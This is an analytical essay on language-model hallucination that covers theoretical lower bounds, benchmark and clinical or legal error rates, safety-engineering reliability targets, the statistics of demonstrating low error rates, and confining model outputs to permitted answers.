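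If just over 99.5% of questions have at most 20 characters from a 27-character alphabet, the paper's formula requires more than 10³⁴ training examples to guarantee a hallucination rate below 1% with 99% confidence. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that this is impractical, and that any algorithm needs a huge amount of data if it can assume nothing about language. They argue that when a real model hallucinates, the cause is its data or its algorithm, not the diagonal argument. I think that is right, but it doesn't settle whether hallucination can be made rare enough in practice, because Rote Memorizer fails on questions it has never seen, and real training sets leave out many questions.

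### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala measure this gap in the data with the missing mass, the probability that the next true statement from the same source does not appear in the training data. Their theorem covers only arbitrary facts, such as "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday".

Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates it. Suppose a training set has 1,000 statements about lunches, and 500 of them report a fact that appears only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 50% chance that its fact appears nowhere in the rest. The next statement from the same source should report a new fact about as often. The estimate is therefore the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of statements.

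The theorem assumes that all the training data are true, each document contains at most one fact, and false statements far outnumber true ones. It also assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability in real text. Finally, the model must be nearly calibrated, meaning that the statements it generates with some probability z must have an average probability close to z in real text.

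A calibrated model gives unseen statements, taken together, roughly the probability that they have in real text, which is the missing mass. It has no way to tell the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability falls on falsehoods. With at least 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

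where n is the number of training documents and the rate is per generated document. If half of all lunch facts appear once, n is 100 million and there are a million falsehoods for each fact, the bound is 0.5 − 0.0003 − 0.0007, or 49.9%, for a perfectly calibrated model.

No general theorem of this kind could give a much higher minimum rate. Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm, useless as a language model, that memorises the training facts and, at a rate equal to the share of facts seen once, outputs a random unseen statement instead. It is nearly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than that share.

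More training data may not lower the minimum rate of false statements much, because in many natural datasets a roughly constant share of items appears exactly once however large the dataset grows, and because developers remove duplicates from training text.

The theorem does not explain every kind of hallucination, and invented citations are one exception. Published articles usually appear in many places, including reference lists, indexes and their authors' web pages, so few appear only once. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical need to invent references, and suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause. They also find no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts such as arithmetic.

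### Generating is at least as hard as judging

Kalai and colleagues derive a more general bound by comparing the task of writing a valid statement with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid, which they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items in Is-It-Valid are valid statements drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are drawn uniformly from the set E of all plausible errors.

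Any language model can serve as a judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The theorem connects the judge's error rate, err_iiv, to the share of generated outputs that are errors, err:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration at a single probability threshold, 1/|E|. It is the difference between how often the model assigns a probability above that threshold to its own outputs and how often it does so to real text.

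The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies errors in generation. If it accepts 10% of all false statements, the model generates those statements at least 10% of the time, because it gives each one a probability above 1/|E|. If the judge rejects valid statements that make up 10% of real text, and δ is zero, the model also puts 10% of its probability on statements at or below the 1/|E| threshold. The valid statements among them have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the 10% goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake is possible on only half of the test items.

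This covers more than arbitrary facts, since a judge can fail for other reasons. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, cannot tell whether "was completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", because the pronoun that decides it comes too early in the sentence. If both versions are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time. A better model removes that error. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounts the Ds in DEEPSEEK, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells out the word and correctly counts one. Other errors come from problems that no known efficient algorithm can solve, such as decrypting a message without the key.

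### The bound for birthdays

Birthdays are close to an ideal case, because nothing else about a person reveals the date. In the version of the theorem for such facts, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, and "I don't know" is also valid. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of the N training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability, any training algorithm satisfies

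err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays that is 364. Suppose that sr is 0.20, N is 100 million and δ is zero. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.005, and the third is 145.5/10,000, or about 0.015. The error rate is therefore at least about 0.18.

| Training examples N | Third term | Lower bound on error rate |
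| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 0.329 | none (below zero) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.193 |

The larger N gives a higher bound only because the estimate becomes more certain while sr stays at 0.20. In practice, more text about the same people would usually lower sr. The same theorem's upper bound shows that, with 100 million examples, an efficient algorithm can achieve calibration with an error rate of at most about 0.201. The minimum error rate for calibrated models is therefore between 18% and about 20%.

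The earlier theorem of Kalai and Vempala gives no useful lower bound here. With 364 falsehoods for each fact, its third term is 300/364, or 0.82. Subtracting this from 0.20 makes the bound negative.

The 18% is a share of all responses, including abstentions, so if the model abstains on half of all questions, at least 36% of the dates it gives are wrong. The theorem also assumes that people come up in users' questions in the same proportions as in the training data. The error rate is likely to be higher for a genealogy service whose users mostly ask about obscure people.

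### Only base models have to be calibrated

A model can escape the bound by being miscalibrated. In the example above, it would need a δ of at least 0.18 to give no wrong birthdays.

Pretraining tends to push δ toward zero. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training loss when one scales all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together. If δ is not zero, a small rescaling lowers the loss, so training that can make this adjustment will tend to do so. They therefore expect base models to be calibrated and to hallucinate. The derivation does not refer to tokens, so a base model that produced whole documents at once would face the same bound.

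Later training on preferences or tasks has a different objective, and the bound does not require a model to stay calibrated. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that it was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. This suggests that later training can reduce calibration, but the tests measured calibration on four options labelled A to D, which is not the quantity in either theorem. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that the quantity in their theorem may be impossible to measure for real models.

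Kalai and colleagues call hallucination inevitable only for base models. They point out that a system never hallucinates if it answers only the questions stored in a fixed database and returns "I don't know" for all others. They argue that hallucination persists in finished models largely because tests reward guessing. So the best-known statistical theorems set no minimum error rate for a deployed system that can abstain.

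### Saying anything new

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, drop the requirement that a model be calibrated. They define a model as innovating if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. A calibrated model innovates whenever the missing mass is above zero, but an uncalibrated model can too. They prove that a model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates.

Let U be the set of statements that do not appear in the training data, and let K be the largest number of true statements that the world could contain. Let s be any statement in U that the model might output.

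1. By assumption, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Call that probability q.
2. The expected number of true unseen statements is then q × |U|.
3. This number cannot exceed K, so q is at most K/|U|.
4. The chosen statement is therefore false with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|, and if it is false, the model has some chance of hallucinating.

If there are a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones, the conclusion holds with probability at least 99.9999%. This probability is over the possible worlds that fit the training data, so the hallucination rate itself could still be tiny.

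A second theorem does give a rate. With a probability of at least 1 − δ (here just a chosen failure probability),

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δ|U|))

With the same numbers and δ = 0.01, at least 99.99% of the model's new statements are false. The formula does not include the size of the training set. Das and Srivastava therefore show that no training set is large enough to eliminate hallucination, without the extra assumption about expected probabilities that Kalai and Vempala needed.

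A figure of 99.99% is a good reason to doubt that the assumptions describe ordinary use, because language models constantly write new sentences and many of them are true. The equal-likelihood assumption fails whenever someone can infer or check a statement. If Alexa Wilkins ate at Salumeria last Tuesday, then she has eaten there at some point, even if no document says so. Few people have ever written that 572 is less than 120,523, but a model can still get it right.

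The framework also defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text contains. For a model trained on samples of Wikipedia, a correct statement that Wikipedia lacks therefore counts as a hallucination.

Das and Srivastava also consider a weaker assumption, under which an unseen statement can be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one. The guarantee then falls to 1 − rK/|U|. If the evidence makes even one unseen statement 90% likely to be true, rK/|U| has to be at least 0.9, and the guarantee is at most 10%. So the theorem guarantees almost nothing about conclusions that follow from other facts, though it is strong for facts like birthdays.

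Their experiment does not show how far the result extends. They trained n-gram models, which predict each word from the previous n − 1 words, on 2,350 short customer reviews, with n from 2 to 7. The innovation rate was the share of generated texts that did not appear among the reviews. They labelled about 900 generated texts by hand, and four language models also acted as judges. For every judge, the hallucination rate closely tracked the innovation rate.

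However, the judges had to decide whether a text could pass as a review, and had no facts to check it against. N-gram models often produce garbled text, so the experiment mostly shows that such a model tends to produce nonsense when it departs from its training data. In a second test, on invented biographical records, every new record was false. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that this might have been expected, because the records had so little structure. They also suggest that feedback on the truth of outputs could reduce hallucination while a model continues to produce new outputs.

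### What limited memory costs

To abstain, a model must distinguish the facts it has seen from plausible statements it has not. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, calculate how much memory this takes. They remove the missing mass from the problem by counting every unseen statement as false, so a model with unlimited memory could be perfect.

The model in their analysis gives each statement a confidence score between 0 and 1. True statements are random and very rare among all plausible ones. The central theorem is that the minimum memory, in bits per fact, equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of scores for facts and the distribution of scores for falsehoods. This is a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another:

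bits per fact = Σ P_fact(score) × log₂(P_fact(score) / P_false(score))

If the training penalty is the usual logarithmic loss, the best use of limited memory has a surprising form. The model gives every fact the same high score. It gives most falsehoods a score of zero, but it gives a share q of them exactly the same high score as the facts. The sum then has only one term, log₂(1/q), so a model that stores b bits per fact has

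q = 2⁻ᵇ

The table shows what this implies if there are a million plausible falsehoods for each fact, which is an invented figure.

| Bits stored per fact | Share of falsehoods that look like facts | Such falsehoods per fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 31,250 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 977 |
| 20 | 1 in about 1 million | about 1 |
| 30 | 1 in about 1 billion | about 0.001 |

The share q is a rate per false statement tested, and the rate per answer depends on which statements come up. No confidence threshold can remove these errors without also rejecting every fact.

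A model can accept fewer falsehoods if it also rejects some true statements. According to the formula, a model with ten bits of memory per fact that rejected half of all true statements could reduce the share of falsehoods it accepts from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 4 million. Reducing the share to zero would require unlimited memory or a model that rejected everything.

Guo and Li tested the prediction on small transformers, with between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters, trained to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Some false strings did score in the same high range as the true ones. In the case they report in most detail, the measured divergence was about 12% above the theoretical minimum. They also fine-tuned the pretrained model Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 random identity numbers or real book numbers (ISBNs). Over twelve runs, the divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum. Pretraining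 made learning faster but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off.

These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and nobody knows how many bits a large model uses to store any particular family of facts. Guo and Li argue that the number can be much lower than the model's size suggests, because random facts share the model's capacity with grammar and reasoning, which reduce the training loss more. If so, memory limits could explain the invented references that the missing mass does not. These limits apply only to facts stored in the model, so a system that looks facts up in an external database can avoid them.

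### Safe output and the full range of true output

Another line of theory concerns how much a model must leave unsaid to avoid errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes the basic setting, "language generation in the limit", which Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024. An adversary picks a target language (an infinite set of valid strings) from a collection known to the algorithm, then reveals the valid strings one at a time. After each one, the algorithm must output a string not yet revealed, and it gets no feedback on whether that string is valid.

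Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that if the collection is countable (its languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), some algorithm makes only finitely many errors, without ever identifying the target language. Computer programs can be numbered this way, so the result covers any collection of languages that programs can recognise.

An example shows how caution makes this possible. Suppose each language consists of the multiples of some whole number, and the adversary has revealed 12, 24 and 36. The target might be the multiples of 4, 6 or 12. Multiples of 12 are safe in every case, but 16 is wrong if the target is the multiples of 6 or 12. If the target is the multiples of 4, keeping to multiples of 12 leaves out two thirds of it until the adversary reveals more.

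An algorithm that avoids errors may produce only a vanishing share of the target language. Kalai and colleagues summarise related work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Panigrahi and colleagues report that Kleinberg and Wei later eased this trade-off with an algorithm that makes only finitely many errors on any countable collection of languages and still produces at least half of the target language, measured as a long-run density. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the adversary that supplies the examples might reveal the other half first.

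Panigrahi and colleagues study algorithms that may keep making errors forever at a limited rate, counted per output. For any rate above zero, they construct a collection of languages that an algorithm can generate at that error rate but at no lower one. In another collection, an algorithm can eventually stop making errors but covers a vanishing share of the target language, and no permitted rate of false output increases that share.

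These collections are uncountable, so they are too rich for any list of programs to describe, and they probably do not resemble a medical or legal vocabulary. The positive results guarantee that errors stop after some finite time, but the algorithm gets no signal when that time has come, so a hospital could not tell whether its system had made its last mistake.

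## How often current systems hallucinate, and how rarely high-stakes use allows

The theorems set no minimum error rate for a finished system that can say "I don't know", so only measurement can show how often such systems hallucinate. Published rates range from 1% to over 50%, and much of that spread comes from what the testers counted and what they divided that count by.

### Factual questions without a source

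*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall that penalises wrong guesses but not refusals. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs the test, and the current version, 1.1, has 3,000 open-ended questions on business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. According to the company's published methodology, each model gets one attempt at each question, without tools such as web search.

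In November 2026 a news article by Voss (2026), *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, presented this test's figure for a Google model as the share of factual questions on which it hallucinates. That is a misreading. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the definition:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The rate's denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The rate also depends on the reasoning setting. The results page lists 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning, but *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports 11% at high reasoning. Voss's article implies that the model got at least 45% of the questions right. If so, a rate of 4.2% means that it gave false answers to at most 2.3% of all questions.

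The benchmark's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the other rates can be calculated. The table does this from rounded scores, so most of its figures could be off by about a point, and the 57% by several points. The fourth column excludes partly correct answers.

| Model (reasoning setting) | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions answered | Official hallucination rate |
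| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 7% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 21% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 13% | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher official rate than Claude Opus 5.5, even though it gives fewer wrong answers and more right ones. The rate's denominator excludes questions answered correctly, and Fable gets so many right that few remain. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate of the four and gives about a sixth as many wrong answers as Fable, but it leaves about half of the questions without a full answer. Whether Fable or Argon is safer depends on what users do when they get no answer.

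A low hallucination rate is not evidence of knowledge, either. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier 2026 snapshot of the results from Artificial Analysis.

These figures probably overstate how often the same models mislead an ordinary user, because version 1.1 dropped the questions that had become too easy and many deployed systems can search the web. Training on leaked questions does not seem to be a large problem, since 86 models' scores on the public questions were on average within 0.2 points of their scores on the private ones.

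Progress has been fast. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that when the benchmark launched, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% on that first version. A year later, Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% on a harder version. Added knowledge alone probably doesn't explain such a large drop, and it is more likely that Google trained the newer model to abstain.

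### Civic questions and legal documents

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers at the UK charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions, all ones that British citizens might actually ask, to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many of the answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods around sensitive topics such as asylum support.

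Checking answers against a reference list might not catch the errors that Full Fact found. Chatbots presented outdated rules or figures as current, and several described rules that apply in one of the UK's four nations as if they applied in all of them. A checker would approve these statements if its source was out of date or covered the wrong nation.

Rates can be much lower when a model is given the relevant documents. In Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, an agent receives the documents for each of 120 legal tasks and writes memos, deposition summaries and similar work. One AI judge lists suspected false assertions, and another decides whether to uphold each one. Artificial Analysis reports the lowest counts for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, at 0.03 material hallucinations per task, which works out to three or four for each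 model across the 120 tasks.

The check flags contradictions of the documents, content wrongly attributed to them, and specific claims about the matter with no basis in the record. It does not cover invented citations to case law and statutes, which have embarrassed many lawyers. Artificial Analysis also found GPT-6 Sol effective for this check, but that model comes from the same developer as the two models with the lowest counts. The company found little favouritism among the judges that grade the rest of the work, but those judges are a different panel. The low counts are encouraging, though a human audit of the same documents would make them more convincing.

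### Hospital records and court filings

There is less evidence from deployed systems. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues. They evaluated Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises patient records, across seven hospitals. An automated detector broke 671 summaries into 40,452 small statements and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations, or about seven per summary.

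In validation, the detector agreed with physicians on 97% of 295 statements and disagreed on nine. If it disagreed with them at the same rate across the full set, the true hallucination rate would be between about 9%, if every disagreement was a false alarm, and about 15%, if every one was a missed hallucination. The actual uncertainty is wider than this range because the 295 statements came from only five summaries.

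The hallucination rate does not include omissions. The tool drew on an average of only 5.8% of the notes available for a patient. Its summaries were also inconsistent when regenerated, with only 37.9% of 385 pairs matching in meaning.

*CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked AI-written clinical summaries by hand and found a much lower rate of hallucination. Of 12,999 sentences, 1.47% contained a hallucination, and the clinicians judged 44% of these to be critical, or about one critical hallucination in every 155 sentences. Omissions were more than twice as common, at 3.45%.

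The gap between 12% and 1.5% doesn't rank the tools, because the studies differ in the task, the unit counted and who did the judging. Radiology widens the range further. Ye and colleagues cite a finding from work on a detector called RadFlag that about 40% of the sentences in AI-written radiology reports may contain hallucinations, even when strong models write them.

A scoping review by Heydari and Alavi (2026), *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, found that little of the medical literature on hallucination is empirical. They kept 21 of the 2,051 records their search returned, and only five of those were empirical studies. The rest were reviews, concept papers or opinion. The evidence is somewhat better than this count implies, because the five do not include the study by Asgari and colleagues.

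The best-known figure for law is a public tracker's count of US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI. Voss reports that the count had reached 1,598 by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, a court fined two attorneys more than $110,000 for briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations.

This count cannot give a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. The 1,598 bad filings would be 0.16% of a million, or 8% of 20,000. The eightfold rise in a year could have happened even if models improved, as long as many more lawyers started using them or courts got better at noticing the errors. The count does show that invented citations regularly get past the lawyers who sign the documents. Checking whether a case exists takes a few minutes, so errors that are harder to check probably get through more often.

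### What "low enough" means

No single rate is low enough for every use. A sensible place to start is the number of harmful events that an operator and the people affected could accept in a year:

harmful events per year = N × p × (1 − c) × h

N is the number of outputs per year, and p is the hallucination rate per output. c is the share of hallucinations that someone catches in time, and h is the share of the remaining hallucinations that do harm.

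Suppose a hospital group produces 10,000 clinical notes a year with 30 sentences each, or 300,000 sentences in total. At the rates Asgari and colleagues found, about 4,400 of these sentences contain a hallucination, and about 1,900 of those are critical. If reviewers catch 90% of them, about 190 critical errors a year remain in the records. Reducing that to one a year without better reviewing would require the hallucination rate to fall from 1.47% to about 1 in 13,000 sentences. The note volumes and the 90% are invented, but a system that looks quite accurate can easily have an error rate 100 times higher than its users need.

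A high volume of requests can by itself require a very low hallucination rate. A service that handles ten requests a second answers about 315 million a year. If its operator can accept one bad output a year, the rate must be at most about 3 in a billion. If the operator can accept one a day, the rate can be as high as about 1 in 864,000.

The share of errors that people catch, c, is the least certain term in the formula. In the hospital survey that Yesil Science describes, 45.9% of clinicians felt comfortable relying on the tool's output with little verification. Yesil Science treats this as a sign of distrust, but for a tool with about seven flagged statements per summary, it could equally be a sign of too much trust. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as the model improves, because it is hard to stay alert for an error that appears once in a thousand notes. If so, cutting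 p by a factor of ten would reduce the harm by less than a factor of ten.

Errors from the same system differ in severity. A wrong date for a routine check-up might lead to an extra phone call, while a wrong dose could kill the patient. Separate error limits for doses, diagnoses and allergies would make more sense than one limit for a whole document, especially since a confined system could treat these fields differently from the surrounding prose.

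The people whom a system replaces or assists also make mistakes. Ye and colleagues cite a comparison by Williams and colleagues of discharge narratives, which recount what happened during a patient's hospital stay. Those written by language models contained an average of 2.91 errors each, and those written by physicians contained 1.82. Both figures include omissions and inaccuracies as well as hallucinations. On this measure, a model could match physicians by making 37% fewer errors, which is a much less strict requirement than 3 in a billion.

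Matching the human error rate is a reasonable standard for many tasks, but it can mislead. Thousands of copies of one model can make the same mistake on the same day, whereas different physicians make different mistakes. A model and a physician can also have the same average error rate while one's errors are far more dangerous. A tool that makes documents easier to produce tends to increase their number, so total errors may rise even if the rate per document does not.

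### Failure rates from safety engineering

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants have long worked with numerical targets. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels, with one scale for functions needed at most once a year and another for functions in frequent or continuous use.

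| Safety integrity level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column assumes at most one demand a year, so it is not a suitable scale for language models that answer requests far more often. By its failure rates alone, Gemini 4 Argon, which answered 2% of questions wrongly, would fall within level 1, and a model that was wrong once in 50,000 answers would reach level 4. But at ten requests a second, even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce about 3,150 failures a year.

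The right-hand column applies to a busy service. One dangerous output a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than ten times the upper limit for level 1. A service handling ten requests a second could meet that limit only if fewer than about 3 in 10 billion outputs were dangerous.

Even with the right column, the comparison is loose. The standard's numbers apply to dangerous failures of a defined function, such as closing a valve when the pressure passes a limit. A general chatbot has no such function, so someone would first have to decide which false statements are dangerous and to whom. The valve also has a safe state. A language model can abstain as its equivalent, but "I don't know" is not always safe, for example when a nurse needs to know a dose immediately.

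More fundamentally, the numerical bands are targets for random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay, whose rate engineers can estimate from data on similar parts. Software faults are systematic, meaning that the same conditions trigger them every time. Because their rate is so hard to establish, the standard deals with them mainly through requirements on how developers specify, write and check the software. Hallucinations resemble software faults more than worn relays, since a model that has a drug's maximum dose wrong will probably give the wrong dose to everyone who asks.

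The order of work does carry over. Safety engineers decide how often they can accept the hazard, subtract what other protections achieve, and assign the remainder to the system as its target. For an AI system, this target is the p in the formula above.

### What an error-free test proves

Suppose an operator settles on a target of 1 in 10,000 and wants to know whether a system meets it. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for n gives

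n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n error-free cases, one can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. To support a rate of 1 in 10,000, a test therefore needs about 30,000 graded cases without a single error. If one error turns up, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the test needs about 47,000 cases.

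| Use (invented volumes) | Tolerated bad outputs | Highest acceptable rate | Error-free cases needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A lawyer who files 50 briefs a year | 1 in 40 years | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| A clinic that writes 200 notes a day | 1 a year | 1 in 73,000 | 219,000 |
| A service at ten requests a second | 1 a day | 1 in 864,000 | 2.6 million |
| The same service | 1 a year | 1 in 315 million | 946 million |

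Current tests are far smaller than this. Even if a model had completed all 120 legal tasks without a material hallucination, the result would show only that its rate is below about 2.5% of tasks. Four hallucinations in 120 tasks, roughly the best result so far, are compatible with a true average of up to about 0.076 per task.

Grading the answers takes much more labor than generating them. At five minutes per answer, one person working full-time could grade 30,000 answers in about 15 months. Grading 946 million would take about 39,000 person-years.

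Automated graders are fast enough, but their own errors limit what a test can show. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of correct answers, a test of 30,000 answers produces about 300 false alarms, while a model that just meets the target produces about three real errors. Someone then has to review every flag. Errors that the grader misses also raise the upper bound that the test can place on the model's error rate. The detector that Ye and colleagues built catches 90.9% of statements that contradict the patient's record. If it found no errors in 30,000 answers, the bound would be about 1 in 9,100 instead of 1 in 10,000, assuming it misses the model's errors no more often than it missed those in its own test.

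Independent samples are just as hard to get. Full Fact's 22 questions, asked every day for ten weeks, produce about 1,540 answers per chatbot. If a chatbot answered all of them correctly, the rule of three would suggest an error rate below 0.2%. But asking the same question 70 times mostly shows how stable the answer is. With 22 error-free questions, the upper bound on the chatbot's error rate across questions is about 13% (the approximation 3/n is slightly high for small n). The hospital study's 40,452 statements likewise come from 671 summaries, so its effective sample size is somewhere between those two numbers.

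The test cases must also resemble future use. An answer about a benefit or a voting rule can suddenly become wrong when the rules change, even if the model stays the same. Users may ask about rarer diseases than the testers did. A developer who replaces the model must, strictly speaking, restart the count, although results from the old version may justify some confidence in the new one.

### The 1993 arguments

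Aviation faced this problem decades before language models. Regulators and engineers wanted flight-control software to fail less than about once in a billion hours, but in 1993 two pairs of researchers independently argued that no feasible amount of testing could show such a low rate.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli focused on how long the tests would take. By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 34 years.

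They also considered getting around this by having several teams write separate versions of a program and taking a majority vote. If each of two versions fails once in 10,000 cases, which is easy enough to test, and the failures are independent, both fail only once in 100 million. However, experiments had shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Confirming that the failures are independent enough requires observing how rarely they coincide, which takes as many tests as measuring the combined system directly.

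This objection is fairly strong when one language model is used to check another. Two models trained on much the same text may well make the same errors. If a model errs in 1% of cases and its checker misses 1% of errors on average, the rate of uncaught errors is as low as 1 in 10,000 only if the checker does no worse than its average on this model's errors.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a rational observer should believe after a long run without failures. In a version for discrete answers, an observer begins with no idea of the error rate and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n correct answers, the probability that the next m are also correct is

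(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

For m = n, this is almost exactly one half. So after 30,000 correct answers, there is only an even chance that the next 30,000 will be free of errors. To be 99% sure of no errors in the next 30,000, the observer would first need to see about 3 million correct answers.

An observer who starts out strongly confident in the system will end up more confident than this. Littlewood and Strigini accept that, but most of the observer's final confidence comes from the starting belief rather than the test, and that belief needs its own support. They looked at several other kinds of evidence, including good development practice and experience with similar products, and found that none could justify the required level of confidence.

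Language models are faster to test than flight software, because a developer can run millions of prompts in an afternoon. The bottleneck is knowing the right answer to each prompt and choosing prompts that match future use. When a program can check answers exactly, as with arithmetic, tests with hundreds of millions of cases are feasible. Clinical notes and legal advice need human graders, which makes an error rate of 1 in 10,000 expensive to verify and a rate of a few in a billion impossible to verify in practice.

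Both papers concern what testing can demonstrate, so a system might be that reliable even if no one could show it from its track record. They also do not rule out mathematical proof about what a system can do. If a program can output only doses from a fixed table, that restriction holds for every future prompt, including those no tester thought of, though a permitted dose can still be wrong for the patient.

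## What confining the output space would have to achieve

A fixed table of doses restricts every answer a system will ever give, but the restriction prevents false answers only if it rules out all of them. In terms of the permitted set A(x) and the valid set V(x), a confined system cannot hallucinate if, for every input x,

A(x) ⊆ V(x)

In words, every permitted output has to be a valid answer to the question at hand.

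Confining a model to a list of true sentences would not satisfy this condition, because a true sentence can still be a wrong answer. "Sydney is the largest city in Australia" is true, but it is the wrong answer to a question about the capital. A sentence that correctly gives the adult dose of a drug is a dangerous answer to a question about a toddler's dose.

If the list of permitted answers is the same for every question, each entry has to be a valid answer to all of them, and hardly anything except "I don't know" qualifies. A useful list A(x) therefore has to depend on the question x, and working out which answers to permit for a question is a large part of answering it.

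The condition allows A(x) to leave out valid outputs. Leaving out "It's Canberra." does no harm if "Canberra" is still available. But if A(x) leaves out every correct answer, the system has to abstain, which lowers its coverage.

### What blocking leaves behind

Suppose a hospital asks a model for doses. On every request, the model assigns 90% probability to the right dose, 6% to doses that are not in the hospital's dose table, and 4% to doses that are in the table but wrong for the patient. (These numbers are invented.) The total risk of 10% is the sum of the 6% outside A(x) and the 4% inside A(x) but outside V(x).

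Blocking the unlisted doses removes the 6%. The other probabilities then have to be rescaled to sum to one, so the wrong listed doses rise from 4% to 4/94, or about 4.3%. In general,

risk after blocking = p(permitted but invalid) / p(permitted)

where both probabilities come from the model before blocking. The result is zero only if the model gives no probability to permitted but invalid outputs.

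Even the fall from 10% to 4.3% depends on the model splitting its probability the same way on every request. Suppose instead that it is always right on nine requests out of ten, and on the tenth puts 60% of its probability on unlisted doses and 40% on wrong listed ones. The averages are still 90% correct, 6% unlisted and 4% listed but wrong. But on the tenth request, blocking replaces every unlisted dose with a wrong listed one, so the overall error rate stays at 10%. Abstaining whenever the model draws an unlisted dose is safer.

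| Design | Right | Abstains | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No confinement | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Block and rescale, same split on every request | 95.7% | 0% | 4.3% |
| Block and rescale, errors bunched on a tenth of requests | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Abstain when the draw is unlisted (either case) | 90% | 6% | 4% |

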